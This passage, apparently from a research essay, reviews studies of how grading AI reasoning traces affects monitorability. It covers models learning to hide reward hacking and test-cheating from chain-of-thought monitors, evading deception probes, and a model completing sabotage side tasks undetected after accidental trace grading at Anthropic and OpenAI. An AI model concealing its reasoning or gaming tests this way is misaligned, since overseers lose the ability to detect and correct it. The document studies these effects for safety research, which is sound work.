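Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on OpenAI's models and training system, but *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced the effect on open models in two environments. One used MBPP, a collection of basic programming problems that a model can solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, only cheating could earn the reward, so the penalty had no honest behaviour to encourage. When the reward depended on both the task and the monitor, models learned to produce harmless-looking traces while continuing to cheat.

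The study also used linear probes to detect cheating from the models' internal activity. The probes used only activity from the reasoning stage, but they still caught a high share of the cheating after the text monitor had stopped catching it. So the model's internal activity still contained information about the cheating while it wrote a trace that didn't mention it. A probe can respond to any internal pattern that accompanies cheating, so this doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive.

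Probes may depend on the words that an obfuscated trace leaves out. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example of the behaviour than to a random example without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Removing textual evidence of the behaviour lowered the AUROC by between 0.08 and 0.38. In models trained to underperform deliberately without saying so, the probes scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 in an ordinary evaluation. The probes in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* evidently did better than this, but a high detection rate alone doesn't show how many honest runs they would also flag.

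The other reason is that training can also teach a model to evade a probe. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained coding models with penalties from deception probes. Some models remained honest, and others learned to evade the probe. Hochberg reanalysed 266 of these runs and found that 119 ended with a low probe score. In 75 of those, the share of solutions that passed the test visible to the model was more than 10 percentage points higher than the share that passed all the tests. Such a gap suggests that many solutions fitted the visible test without solving the problem, though it does not prove deliberate cheating.

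Developers can avoid this pressure by keeping probes out of the reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes and then uses models to review and investigate. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the training rewards for flagged attempts unchanged because it does not want to select for concealment.

### Chance differences between training runs

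Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested how much the result varies between runs with the same settings. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on MBPP problems with one visible test and several hidden ones, and rewarded it only for passing the visible test. The model cheated mainly by hard-coding the answer that test expected.

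Zhou and Tao's monitors estimated how early in the trace the model had settled on its final answer, rather than looking for stated plans, because a model that cheats in this way can settle on its answer immediately. Early commitment lowered the reward, but the model received no information about the monitor. Zhou and Tao tested two versions, one that checked the trace at five points and one that checked it once. They ran each version three times with different random seeds, for 120 training steps, and then examined 128 attempts from each run. The table shows the share of attempts that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

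| Monitor | Lowest run | Middle run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked five points | 15.6% | 88.3% | 93.8% |
| Checked one point | 9.4% | 13.3% | 93.0% |

The median monitor score was zero at the end of all six runs. A developer who relied on that score could not have told the run with 9.4% from the run with 93.0%, although both used the same monitor and settings. We might expect such different outcomes if honest solutions and undetected cheats earn the same reward, since chance events early in training could affect which of them spreads.

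The penalty may have helped. A run with no monitor ended at 98.4%, and three runs with a probe that was ineffective during training ended between 95.3% and 96.9%. None of these four runs had a low rate, while three of the six in the table did. This is weak evidence, because even if the penalty had no effect, all three low runs would be among the six in the table about one time in six by chance. Zhou and Tao also don't claim that the low rates would have lasted with more training.

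### Concealment on tasks outside the training

If a model learned to stop mentioning only the kind of cheating that the developer had penalised, its traces could still reveal other kinds. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (2026).

The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, which their instructions told them to ignore. The reward favoured the answer that the leak pointed to, and a second model imposed a penalty if the trace revealed that the model was using it. There were four kinds of question:

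- general knowledge questions with leaked but incorrect scores from a grader
- factual questions in which the user first stated a belief
- choices between pieces of code, with a leaked set of tests that the wrong one would pass
- moral choices in which the corrupt option benefited the user

Each run trained on three kinds, together with 800 ordinary questions, and kept the fourth for testing. The researchers also tested the models on medical questions in which the user had a false and dangerous belief. They repeated the training with four random seeds.

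On the kinds of question used in training, the models almost always took the rewarded answer, and the monitor flagged almost none of their traces. In the clearest runs, the same happened with the unseen kind of question and with the medical questions. The published graphs show these runs, so the typical effect may be weaker. Special tags had marked the leaked information in training. When the researchers removed the tags and put the information into ordinary sentences, Qwen3-8B still concealed its use of the leak on two of the four unseen kinds of question, but not consistently on the others. This suggests that the habit did not depend entirely on the tags. Penalising only the summary that followed the reasoning could also make the traces less revealing, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* had found within the training tasks.

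Some of this silence might have appeared without any penalty. In Anthropic's hint experiments, models seldom mentioned the hints they had learned to follow for a reward, even though nothing penalized them for doing so. Choosing a leaked answer takes no written reasoning, so a model may have had no need to mention the leak. To attribute the silence on new tasks to the penalty, researchers need to compare these models with models that received the same rewards for cheating but no penalty. Baker and colleagues made this comparison on their training tasks, and the model trained without the penalty continued to write openly about cheating.

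The possibility still matters to a developer who wants to penalise only one kind of content. A penalty meant to stop a model from planning to alter tests might also make its traces less informative when it agrees with a user's mistaken medical belief.

### What the student and model studies each establish

The student surveys and OpenAI's experiment are strong in different places.

| | Graded reflections | Penalised traces |
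|---|---|---|
| Record of what really happened | None independent of the student | Results of the original tests |
| Comparison without grading | No random assignment | The same training without the penalty |
| Evidence about motive | Students' own explanations | Inferred from the trace and the action |
| Evidence of benefit | Students report more effort | More honest solutions |
| Spread to other tasks | Untested | Tested in two small models |

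Baker and colleagues changed the reward and then measured both the cheating and the share of it that the monitor caught, so their evidence is causal. Zhou and Tao's results differed between seeds, which is a reason to repeat such experiments several times. But the fall in detection that Baker and colleagues found, from almost perfect to almost none, is large, and researchers have now reproduced it on other models. Their experiment also separates the effect of reading the traces from the effect of grading them, which the student studies can't do. GPT-4o read the traces of both models, and only the model that it graded stopped revealing its cheating.

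The student evidence is better on motive, because the medical student could explain the choice to write fiction. The students in that study also seemed to keep reflecting outside their written work. The probe results are loosely similar, because information that had disappeared from the trace remained inside the model. Researchers can ask the model for its reasons, but they can't treat the answer as independent evidence, because the model's account of its own reasoning is what they doubt. When OpenAI reports that the model "learned to hide its intent", it is interpreting the observation that the model altered a test without clearly stating a plan to do so in its trace.

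Another difference is that OpenAI's monitor penalised one kind of content, which a model could leave out, whereas reflection rubrics reward content such as emotion and lessons learned, which students then add. The invented patients and exaggerated feelings therefore have no direct counterpart in OpenAI's experiment. To look for one, researchers could reward traces for signs of careful reasoning and measure how often the model writes checks that do nothing.

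A student also gets far less practice than a model, perhaps four graded reflections in a year compared with thousands of scored attempts in training. But the nursing student doesn't need trial and error to find the safer incident, because she can read the rubric and choose it before she receives any marks. A few graded essays might therefore do harm, even though OpenAI saw only benefits from the penalty early in training.

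## When grading the content of reasoning hides it and when it does not

When OpenAI penalized a model for stating plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without stating them, but grading a trace does not always have this effect. In some experiments, traces stayed informative even though the model could have earned more reward by hiding something. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026), Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argue that a developer can predict which outcome to expect before training by comparing the text the grader rewards with what the model has to do to succeed.

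### Rewards on the output and rewards on the trace

Kaufmann and colleagues divide the reward into two parts:

R = R_output + R_trace

The output reward depends only on the final answer or action, for example, on whether the code passes its tests. The trace reward depends only on the text of the trace, and it can be negative, such as a penalty for mentioning a plan to cheat. In this account, the trace reward shapes the words of the trace, while the output reward shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever work leads to a good result.

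The two rewards conflict if text that gets a high trace reward cannot describe the computation needed for a high output reward. If a model can pass the tests only by cheating, and the grader penalizes any mention of cheating, then no accurate trace can get both rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that such a model will write something harmless and cheat without describing it.

The rewards are orthogonal if some text can earn the trace reward and still describe the computation accurately. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a reward for writing entirely in capital letters. A model could write out its plan to cheat in capitals without losing any reward, so they expect no effect on monitoring.

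The rewards are aligned if writing text that earns the trace reward makes the model do computations that also improve its output. For example, a grader might penalise invalid steps in a derivation, and a model that has to write valid steps is more likely to reach the right answer. Kaufmann and colleagues expect traces to become more useful to a monitor when the rewards are aligned.

An aligned reward will usually meet the definition of an orthogonal one too, so for monitoring it matters most whether an accurate trace can earn full marks. That depends on the task as well as the grader. When the model can repair the code honestly, an accurate account of the repair earns both rewards, and a penalty for mentioning cheating does no harm. OpenAI's training tasks probably included some that the model could solve honestly and some that it could not, which would explain why its penalised model solved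 more of them honestly and also hid more of its cheating.

### Backdoors and coin flips

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions in two environments. In one, a model had to put a backdoor (a hidden weakness that lets an attacker in) into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, a model had to track a sequence of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about coins. In each environment, they classified several trace rewards as aligned with, orthogonal to or in conflict with the output reward, then measured monitorability after the model had optimised for each pair of rewards. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model adapts to rewards in its prompt without changing its weights.

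As Kaufmann and colleagues predicted, monitorability collapsed under the in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the others. They report that it didn't drop under aligned rewards, not that it rose, so the results support the prediction that aligned rewards do no harm better than the prediction that they help. Traces that were already easy to monitor may have had little room to improve.

In the coin task, the in-conflict reward was a penalty on length. To save space, the model abbreviated its reasoning until it was no longer clear what the reasoning was about. For example, a model might shorten "the coin now shows tails" to "T" and then to "1", which a reader could not connect to a coin. The reward did not penalise mentioning coins, and the model had no misbehaviour to conceal. A trace reward can therefore hide reasoning even if the developer only wanted to save money.

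The in-conflict rewards were also much harder to optimise than the others. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards transparency in current models, which reason in human language and tend to include the critical steps in their traces on hard problems. They suggest that some earlier experiments found no obfuscation because the pressure was too weak to overcome this bias. That is only mildly reassuring, since longer training applies more pressure. OpenAI's penalty, for example, looked entirely beneficial for only about the first quarter of training.

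### When silence pays

An invented example shows how the same kind of penalty can have opposite effects. Suppose a coding model earns an average reward of 0.3 when it works honestly, because it fails most tasks. If it cheats and writes out its plan, it passes every test and earns 1, minus a penalty for mentioning the cheating. If it cheats silently, it avoids the penalty but makes more mistakes, because it has no notes to work from.

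| Strategy | Cheating is easy without notes, fine of 0.5 | Cheating needs notes, fine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheat and write out the plan | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Cheat silently | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When a model can cheat easily without notes, silent cheating earns the highest reward, 0.8. The penalty applies only if the model writes out its plan, so no penalty, however large, can make honest work score higher than silent cheating. Any penalty above 0.2 just makes the model score higher by cheating silently than by cheating openly.

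When the model needs notes to cheat, honest work gets the highest reward, provided the penalty for open cheating exceeds 0.7. A penalty that large brings the reward for open cheating below the 0.3 that honest work gets. With a penalty of 0.5, the model would get the most reward by cheating openly, and the monitor would at least see the plan.

Training therefore favors honest work only if it receives more reward than both silent cheating and open cheating after the penalty. A developer can make open cheating less rewarding than honest work by raising the penalty. To do the same for silent cheating, the developer has to increase the reward for honest work, perhaps with easier tasks, or reduce the reward for silent cheating by repairing the tests.

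These numbers can also change during training. If a model gets better at reasoning without writing, and its reward for silent cheating rises from 0.2 to 0.35, silent cheating becomes the best strategy even though the developer has changed nothing. The example also assumes that the monitor recognises every written plan to cheat. A model that describes its cheat in words the monitor mistakes for ordinary debugging could still write out its plan, avoid the penalty and get a reward close to 1.

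### Length penalties outside the coin task

Long traces are slow and expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten them. The coin task suggests that this would make models harder to monitor, but MacDermott and colleagues had found in 2025 that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three kinds of length pressure on three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with these methods:

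- ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed length, which puts no pressure on attempts that are already short.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and deducts reward for missing it in either direction.
- A group length penalty compares attempts at the same problem and gives a bonus to correct ones that are shorter than the others.

The researchers then tested whether a monitor that read only the trace could tell when something in the prompt had changed the model's answer. In one test, the prompt described a user's opinions, and the model might adjust its advice to please the user. In the other, a medical question included a claim that most doctors or colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. They scored the monitor with a version of OpenAI's measure, on which 1 is perfect.

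Sycophancy remained easy to detect. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began with a summary of the user's profile and connected the answer to it. On the medical questions, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2 under L1 with its smallest target, 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

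The traces failed in two ways at that target. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the misleading sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B still mentioned the colleagues but presented them as agreeing with its own clinical argument in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A monitor would have little reason to think the colleagues' opinion had produced the answer.

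Most of this fits the framework. Admitting that a user's opinion affected the advice takes one sentence, which fits in a short trace. Recording every coin flip takes much more space, so the same penalty can be orthogonal to one task and in conflict with another.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that monitorability depended less on the length of the trace than on how far training had shortened it relative to the original model's. A shortage of space alone doesn't explain this result as well. With the smallest L1 target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did under ThinkPrune, yet its monitorability score was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Heavy compression may change how a model explains its reasoning as well as how much space it has, but the difference in scores could have other causes because the comparison is between different models.

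Length pressure did more damage to faithfulness, which the study measured by whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Before training, the observers (three other language models) predicted Olmo3-7B's answers correctly 64.2% of the time without its trace and 77.9% of the time with it. The trace supplied 38.4% of the improvement that was possible:

(77.9 − 64.2) / (100 − 64.2) ≈ 0.38

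After L1 training, the figure was about 21%. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method, mainly because the models had become less consistent. For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no diabetes for 99% of the others. After training with a medium L1 target, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but this no longer predicted its answers well. The framework does not cover this kind of loss, in which the behaviour changes while the explanation stays much the same.

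### Grading mathematics step by step

The best case for grading reasoning comes from mathematics, where the right answer should come from valid steps. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They used about 800,000 of these labels, on 75,000 solutions, to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give about 0.82, but if one of the ten is doubtful and scores 0.3, the product falls to 0.25.

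The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and used the process reward model to choose the best. Its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, they were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. This is partly because checking only the answer gives credit to solutions that reach it by bad reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final performance between the two methods on primary-school mathematics.

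Lightman and colleagues used these scores only to select among a model's solutions, never to train the model that wrote them, so the model could not learn to write for the grader. Their result shows that step-by-step grading can identify good solutions, but not that reasoning stays informative once a model learns from the grades.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models, which grade individual reasoning steps, early in its work on R1. The team struggled to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that using a model to grade steps would inevitably lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek later used model-based preference rewards, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage because longer training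 on such rewards could lead to hacking.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes an example of this hacking. A process reward model gave much higher scores to steps that resembled thinking than to steps that solved the problem. The model under training wrote more of the former and became what the paper calls an "armchair general". If a grader adds up the step scores, every extra step that scores well raises the total, so the paper proposes judging a solution by its weakest step instead. In other runs, the model reduced its solutions to a single step or to none. The armchair general is the closest counterpart in these studies to the student who adds feelings and lessons because the rubric gives marks for them.

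Still, a grader with more specific criteria can improve reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied solutions in which a model takes confused or invalid steps and then suddenly writes the correct result. When the model had to answer such problems without reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 guesses 83% of the time, which suggests that it had memorised some of the answers. A grader that checks only the answer rewards a remembered answer as much as a derived one.

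Mang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with requirements such as stating the conditions under which a step is valid. A smaller model learned to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on the rubric scores and another on final answers alone.

| Measure | Trained on answers | Trained on rubric scores |
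|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with a "miracle step" | 175 | 50 |
| Solutions that ignored a necessary condition | 232 | 113 |
| Solutions with an error that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The result in the last row got worse. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more places for a small slip. A model could in principle have learned to write a convincing derivation for an answer it remembered. But the rubric-trained model also got more answers right when nobody checked its reasoning, as we would expect if the rewards were aligned.

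The results call for caution because Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged which solutions were sound, although the researchers' own checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. Of the solutions that received the top score of 10, 17.6% still reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. Training lasted only 200 steps, and longer training might have made such solutions more common.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, graded full proofs and also rewarded the model for assessing its own work accurately. A second model, the verifier, gave each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. Assuming that the model describes any flaws correctly when it admits them, the rewards are:

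| Proof, according to the verifier | Model admits the flaws | Model claims the proof is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | 0.24 | 0 |
| Minor errors | 0.62 | 0.50 at most |

A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns a score of 1. Admitting a flaw raises the model's score only when the verifier finds the flaw, and a flawed proof also earns 1 if the verifier misses the flaw. The nursing student has the opposite incentive if an honest admission lowers her mark. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

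The verifier also needed supervision, because early in training it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons, much as a student might make up a fault to fit the rubric. Shao and colleagues added another grader to check whether the flaws it described were real, and the average quality score of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Both the proof and the self-assessment were part of what the model submitted, so by the framework's definition the grade was an output reward. Mathematics is a favourable case because a proof is both the reasoning and the product, and a grader can check its steps without knowing what happened inside the model. Even so, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call reliable labels for individual steps "a central bottleneck" in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*. Their process reward model finds the weakest step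 in a finished solution, and the model that wrote the solution then rewrites everything from that point. Used this way, the process reward model's scores never enter the reward of the model that writes the solution.

### Three kinds of reflection rubric

Applying Kaufmann and colleagues' categories to reflective writing is an inference, because they did not write about students. The categories also need adjusting. Students usually write their reflections after the event, so the useful question is whether a true account of what happened can earn a high mark.

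An aligned rubric would mark reasoning that the student needs for the task. Suppose a nursing student has to give 250 mg of a drug that comes as 125 mg in 5 ml. She calculates the dose as 250 / 125 × 5 = 10 ml. If her tutor marks the working, she can earn the marks by doing the calculation she needs to give a safe dose. Reflection could come close to this if a course marked students on whether they explained an error well enough to prevent it next time, because a false account of the cause would be less useful for preventing it.

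A rubric that requires four headings and correct spelling is orthogonal. The student with the late tablet can describe it under any heading.

A rubric is in conflict with a true account if students lose marks for candour. This happens when a course asks students to be open about errors and then treats an admitted error as evidence of unsafe practice. It can also happen without an error, as with the Australian medical student who failed with a true reflection and earned top marks with invented ones. This still fits the framework's definition of conflict, because the text that earned the marks could not describe what had happened. The framework can therefore cover invention as well as omission.

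A rubric may also look orthogonal but be in conflict in practice. If students believe that a regulator or a court might read their reflections, candour carries a risk that a tutor cannot remove by changing the rubric.

A school could also test this by recording students' errors in a simulated shift, then randomly assigning the students to four groups whose reflections are marked differently. The first group would earn marks for correctly explaining the causes of what went wrong, the second for following a set format, and the third for appearing competent, with deductions for any unsafe practice they described. The fourth would not be graded. Before the students wrote, independent judges who didn't know their results would classify each rubric. If the framework carries over, only the third group should report a clearly smaller share of its recorded errors than the ungraded group. If the format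 group's share were similarly low, that would suggest that grading itself makes students guarded, whatever the rubric contains.

### Traces that were never transparent

The framework assumes that traces are transparent before training begins, and Kaufmann and colleagues focus on cases where the model does important computation in the trace. Many traces do not meet this condition, including most of those in Anthropic's hint experiments. If a trace never contained the relevant reasoning, a developer learns little from knowing that a new trace reward would not hide it.

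In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much the trace matters to the answer by cutting it off at successive points, making the model answer immediately, and checking how much its prediction changed. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B only for right answers, the importance of the trace fell on 19 of 40 tasks. On 18 tasks it ended close to zero, so the answer was in effect determined before the trace began. Where traces ended up both unimportant and uninformative, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The framework makes no useful prediction for such tasks, because their traces contain no important reasoning for a reward to hide.

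The output reward alone can also produce uninformative traces. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model was asked to compare two responses that people had liked equally and was rewarded for preferring the one by Gemini. In the third, the instructions asked for working code, but the reward went to code that passed only some of the tests. On average, the models did what earned the reward in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for control models with correct rewards. Their traces still mostly discussed the stated instructions, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts that broke them.

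This experiment had no trace reward, so the output reward had nothing to conflict with. The result therefore counts against a broad reading of the framework, in which traces stay legible as long as the two rewards do not conflict. It counts less against the narrower version, because a model can write too many words or favour Gemini without any written plan. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) supports both points. In two of its three environments, monitors became much less accurate when the model trained on the task reward alone, and in all three, a reward for satisfying the monitor made them less accurate still.

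A developer also has to know what the output reward requires before classifying a trace reward. This is easy for coin flips, but in a large collection of coding tasks, some tests may have flaws that nobody has noticed. A developer who believes that the model can pass only by writing good code would classify a penalty for mentioning cheating as harmless, since an accurate trace would have no cheating to mention. If the model finds a flaw that it can exploit without writing out how, the same penalty trains it to leave the cheating out of its trace.

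## Accidental grading of reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer can also accidentally grade reasoning traces by sending them to a grader that should receive only the answer. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had done this while training some of their leading models. Because the mistakes affected a small share of the training, they raise the question of how little grading is enough to make traces less informative, which the deliberate experiments mostly leave open.

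A model can adapt to grading it doesn't know about, because training requires only the scores, but a student can hardly do so. If a tutor promised a nursing student that her journal wouldn't count, and the colleague who marks her placement read it by mistake, she might lose marks without ever connecting them with the journal.

### Traces in Anthropic's reward code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. In the model's risk assessment, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task). The error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of scientific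 and technical problems. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Code with access to a trace might not grade it, for example if the code only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total. In some cases, though, the code passed the traces to preference models, which score a response by predicting how much people would like it. A preference model might give a lower score to an attempt whose trace contains an unpleasant thought, even if nobody designed it to judge traces. Anthropic accepted that the error would have subjected the traces to some supervision. It did not know whether this had significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at keeping secrets or reasoning without writing it down.

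Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes two earlier mistakes of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's traces to the graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces also reached the graders, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

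Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could probably have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received, if the inspector knew to look for traces. If 8% of samples contain a trace, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If an error affects 0.01% of samples, the same inspection would miss it 99% of the time.

Redwood Research also points out that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable traces, so protecting them had not been a top priority. This makes the error less surprising, but the traces are still no more trustworthy for anyone who wants to rely on them.

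### The August 2026 figures

Anthropic published new estimates in its August 2026 Risk Report that cover more models than the April disclosure. The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Model | Share of training episodes with exposed traces |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
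| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These are lower bounds. The figure for Mythos Preview is below April's 8%, possibly because the August estimates count only the exposed episodes that Anthropic then trained on. Anthropic admitted that it had believed it had removed almost every source of exposure before it found more. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic's new controls are meant to reduce the share to below 0.1%. In a run of 100 million attempts, that could still be up to 100,000.

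### Signs of damage in Mythos Preview

The best evidence that the exposure did harm comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a long task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in roughly 4–5% of runs when the monitor could read its trace, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6 and below 1% for Sonnet 4.6.

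These rates are all low, but the traces differed more than the rates suggest. With more room to reason, the two older models attempted the side task more often, in over 90% of runs at the highest setting. They mentioned it in nearly every trace, and the monitor flagged them. Mythos Preview's traces stayed on the main task and did not explicitly name the side task. When the monitor could not read the traces, Mythos Preview had only a modest advantage over the older models. Most of its extra success therefore seems to have come from what its traces left out rather than from more discreet actions.

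In April, Anthropic said only that the error could have influenced how the model used its reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's traces, although it saw no evidence that they had become less faithful. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) notes that the model with the highest exposure was noticeably better at concealing illicit behaviour.

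That is suggestive, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the models before it. In early testing, Anthropic found that it could do substantially more reasoning in a single pass through the network, without writing anything. A model that needs fewer notes for the side task would mention it less often even if no grader had ever seen a trace. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without the error, which would be very expensive. Comparing Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, a broadly similar model with about half the exposure, would be a cheaper but weaker check.

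Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models write much less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's models do. He thinks this is largely due to Anthropic's training, but mainly to parts of it other than the accidental grading. If he is right, some of what looks like damage from accidental grading would have happened anyway.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview's traces contained a hidden code, for example one that stored information in the choice of punctuation. It trained two copies of the underlying base model on 9,000 mathematics transcripts from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. One copy learned from the original traces and the other from paraphrases, which would have erased most such codes. The two copies performed about equally well, so the useful content of the traces was probably in their ordinary meaning.

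This test could not reveal omissions, since a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out. Anthropic did find a few training episodes in which the model's internal activity indicated reasoning about how a grader would score its work, but the trace mentioned none of this. In one, the reasoning was about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. So if the exposure changed the traces, the model probably began leaving things out before it began writing in any kind of code. However, the paraphrase test covered only mathematics, and the exposure may not have caused the omissions, since Anthropic's earlier hint experiments showed that models can omit their reasoning about a grader even when they aren't penalized for mentioning it.

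### OpenAI's investigation

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen reasoning traces during the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI had built a system to detect such exposure automatically and used it to search past training runs. It showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

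In its earlier piece about Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. One reason was that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe an intention to misbehave in their traces. That impression may well have been accurate, but it didn't indicate whether a grader had seen the traces.

OpenAI looked for harm in four ways, as Redwood Research describes:

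- It compared the scores of graders that could see the trace with those of graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the trace but had slightly different instructions.
- It tracked its monitorability score through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant.
- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
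- It graded traces on purpose in separate experiments, for example to make them sound more confident, and found that various amounts of training did not change the targeted property much. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to the pressure than the accident had in any released model.

OpenAI concluded from these results that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. For the Instant model, the strongest evidence is the retraining, because it is the closest to a controlled comparison. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the evidence comes from indirect tests, although its traces probably matter more to a monitor because it reasons at greater length.

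### What a rare effect could hide

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that the investigation had removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accident would otherwise have caused. The evidence ruled out a large, easily measured effect, but not a rare and very important one.

Suppose a model states a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the traces the grader sees, and the grader lowers the score of only those attempts. During training, the model might stop mentioning the goal while still having it. Since nothing else in its traces would change, the monitorability score would stay the same.

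The share of all attempts affected in this way would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood Research prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too large. The slip matters somewhat, because the review goes on to argue that even this fraction of OpenAI's training might exceed the amount in almost any published study of how quickly training damages traces. With the right figure, that is harder to believe.

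OpenAI doesn't disclose the scale of its training, but the reviewer guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The corrected share would then be 150 million tokens. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, the grader would have penalised the stated goal about 15,000 times, which could be enough to teach a model to drop one kind of sentence.

The first of OpenAI's tests would probably have missed this. The reviewer thinks two graders that can't see the trace might disagree on 3% of attempts just because their instructions differ. If seeing the trace changed the verdict on another 0.1%, the disagreement would rise only to about 3.1%. Another pair of instructions could easily produce a difference of that size, so a larger sample alone would not solve the problem.

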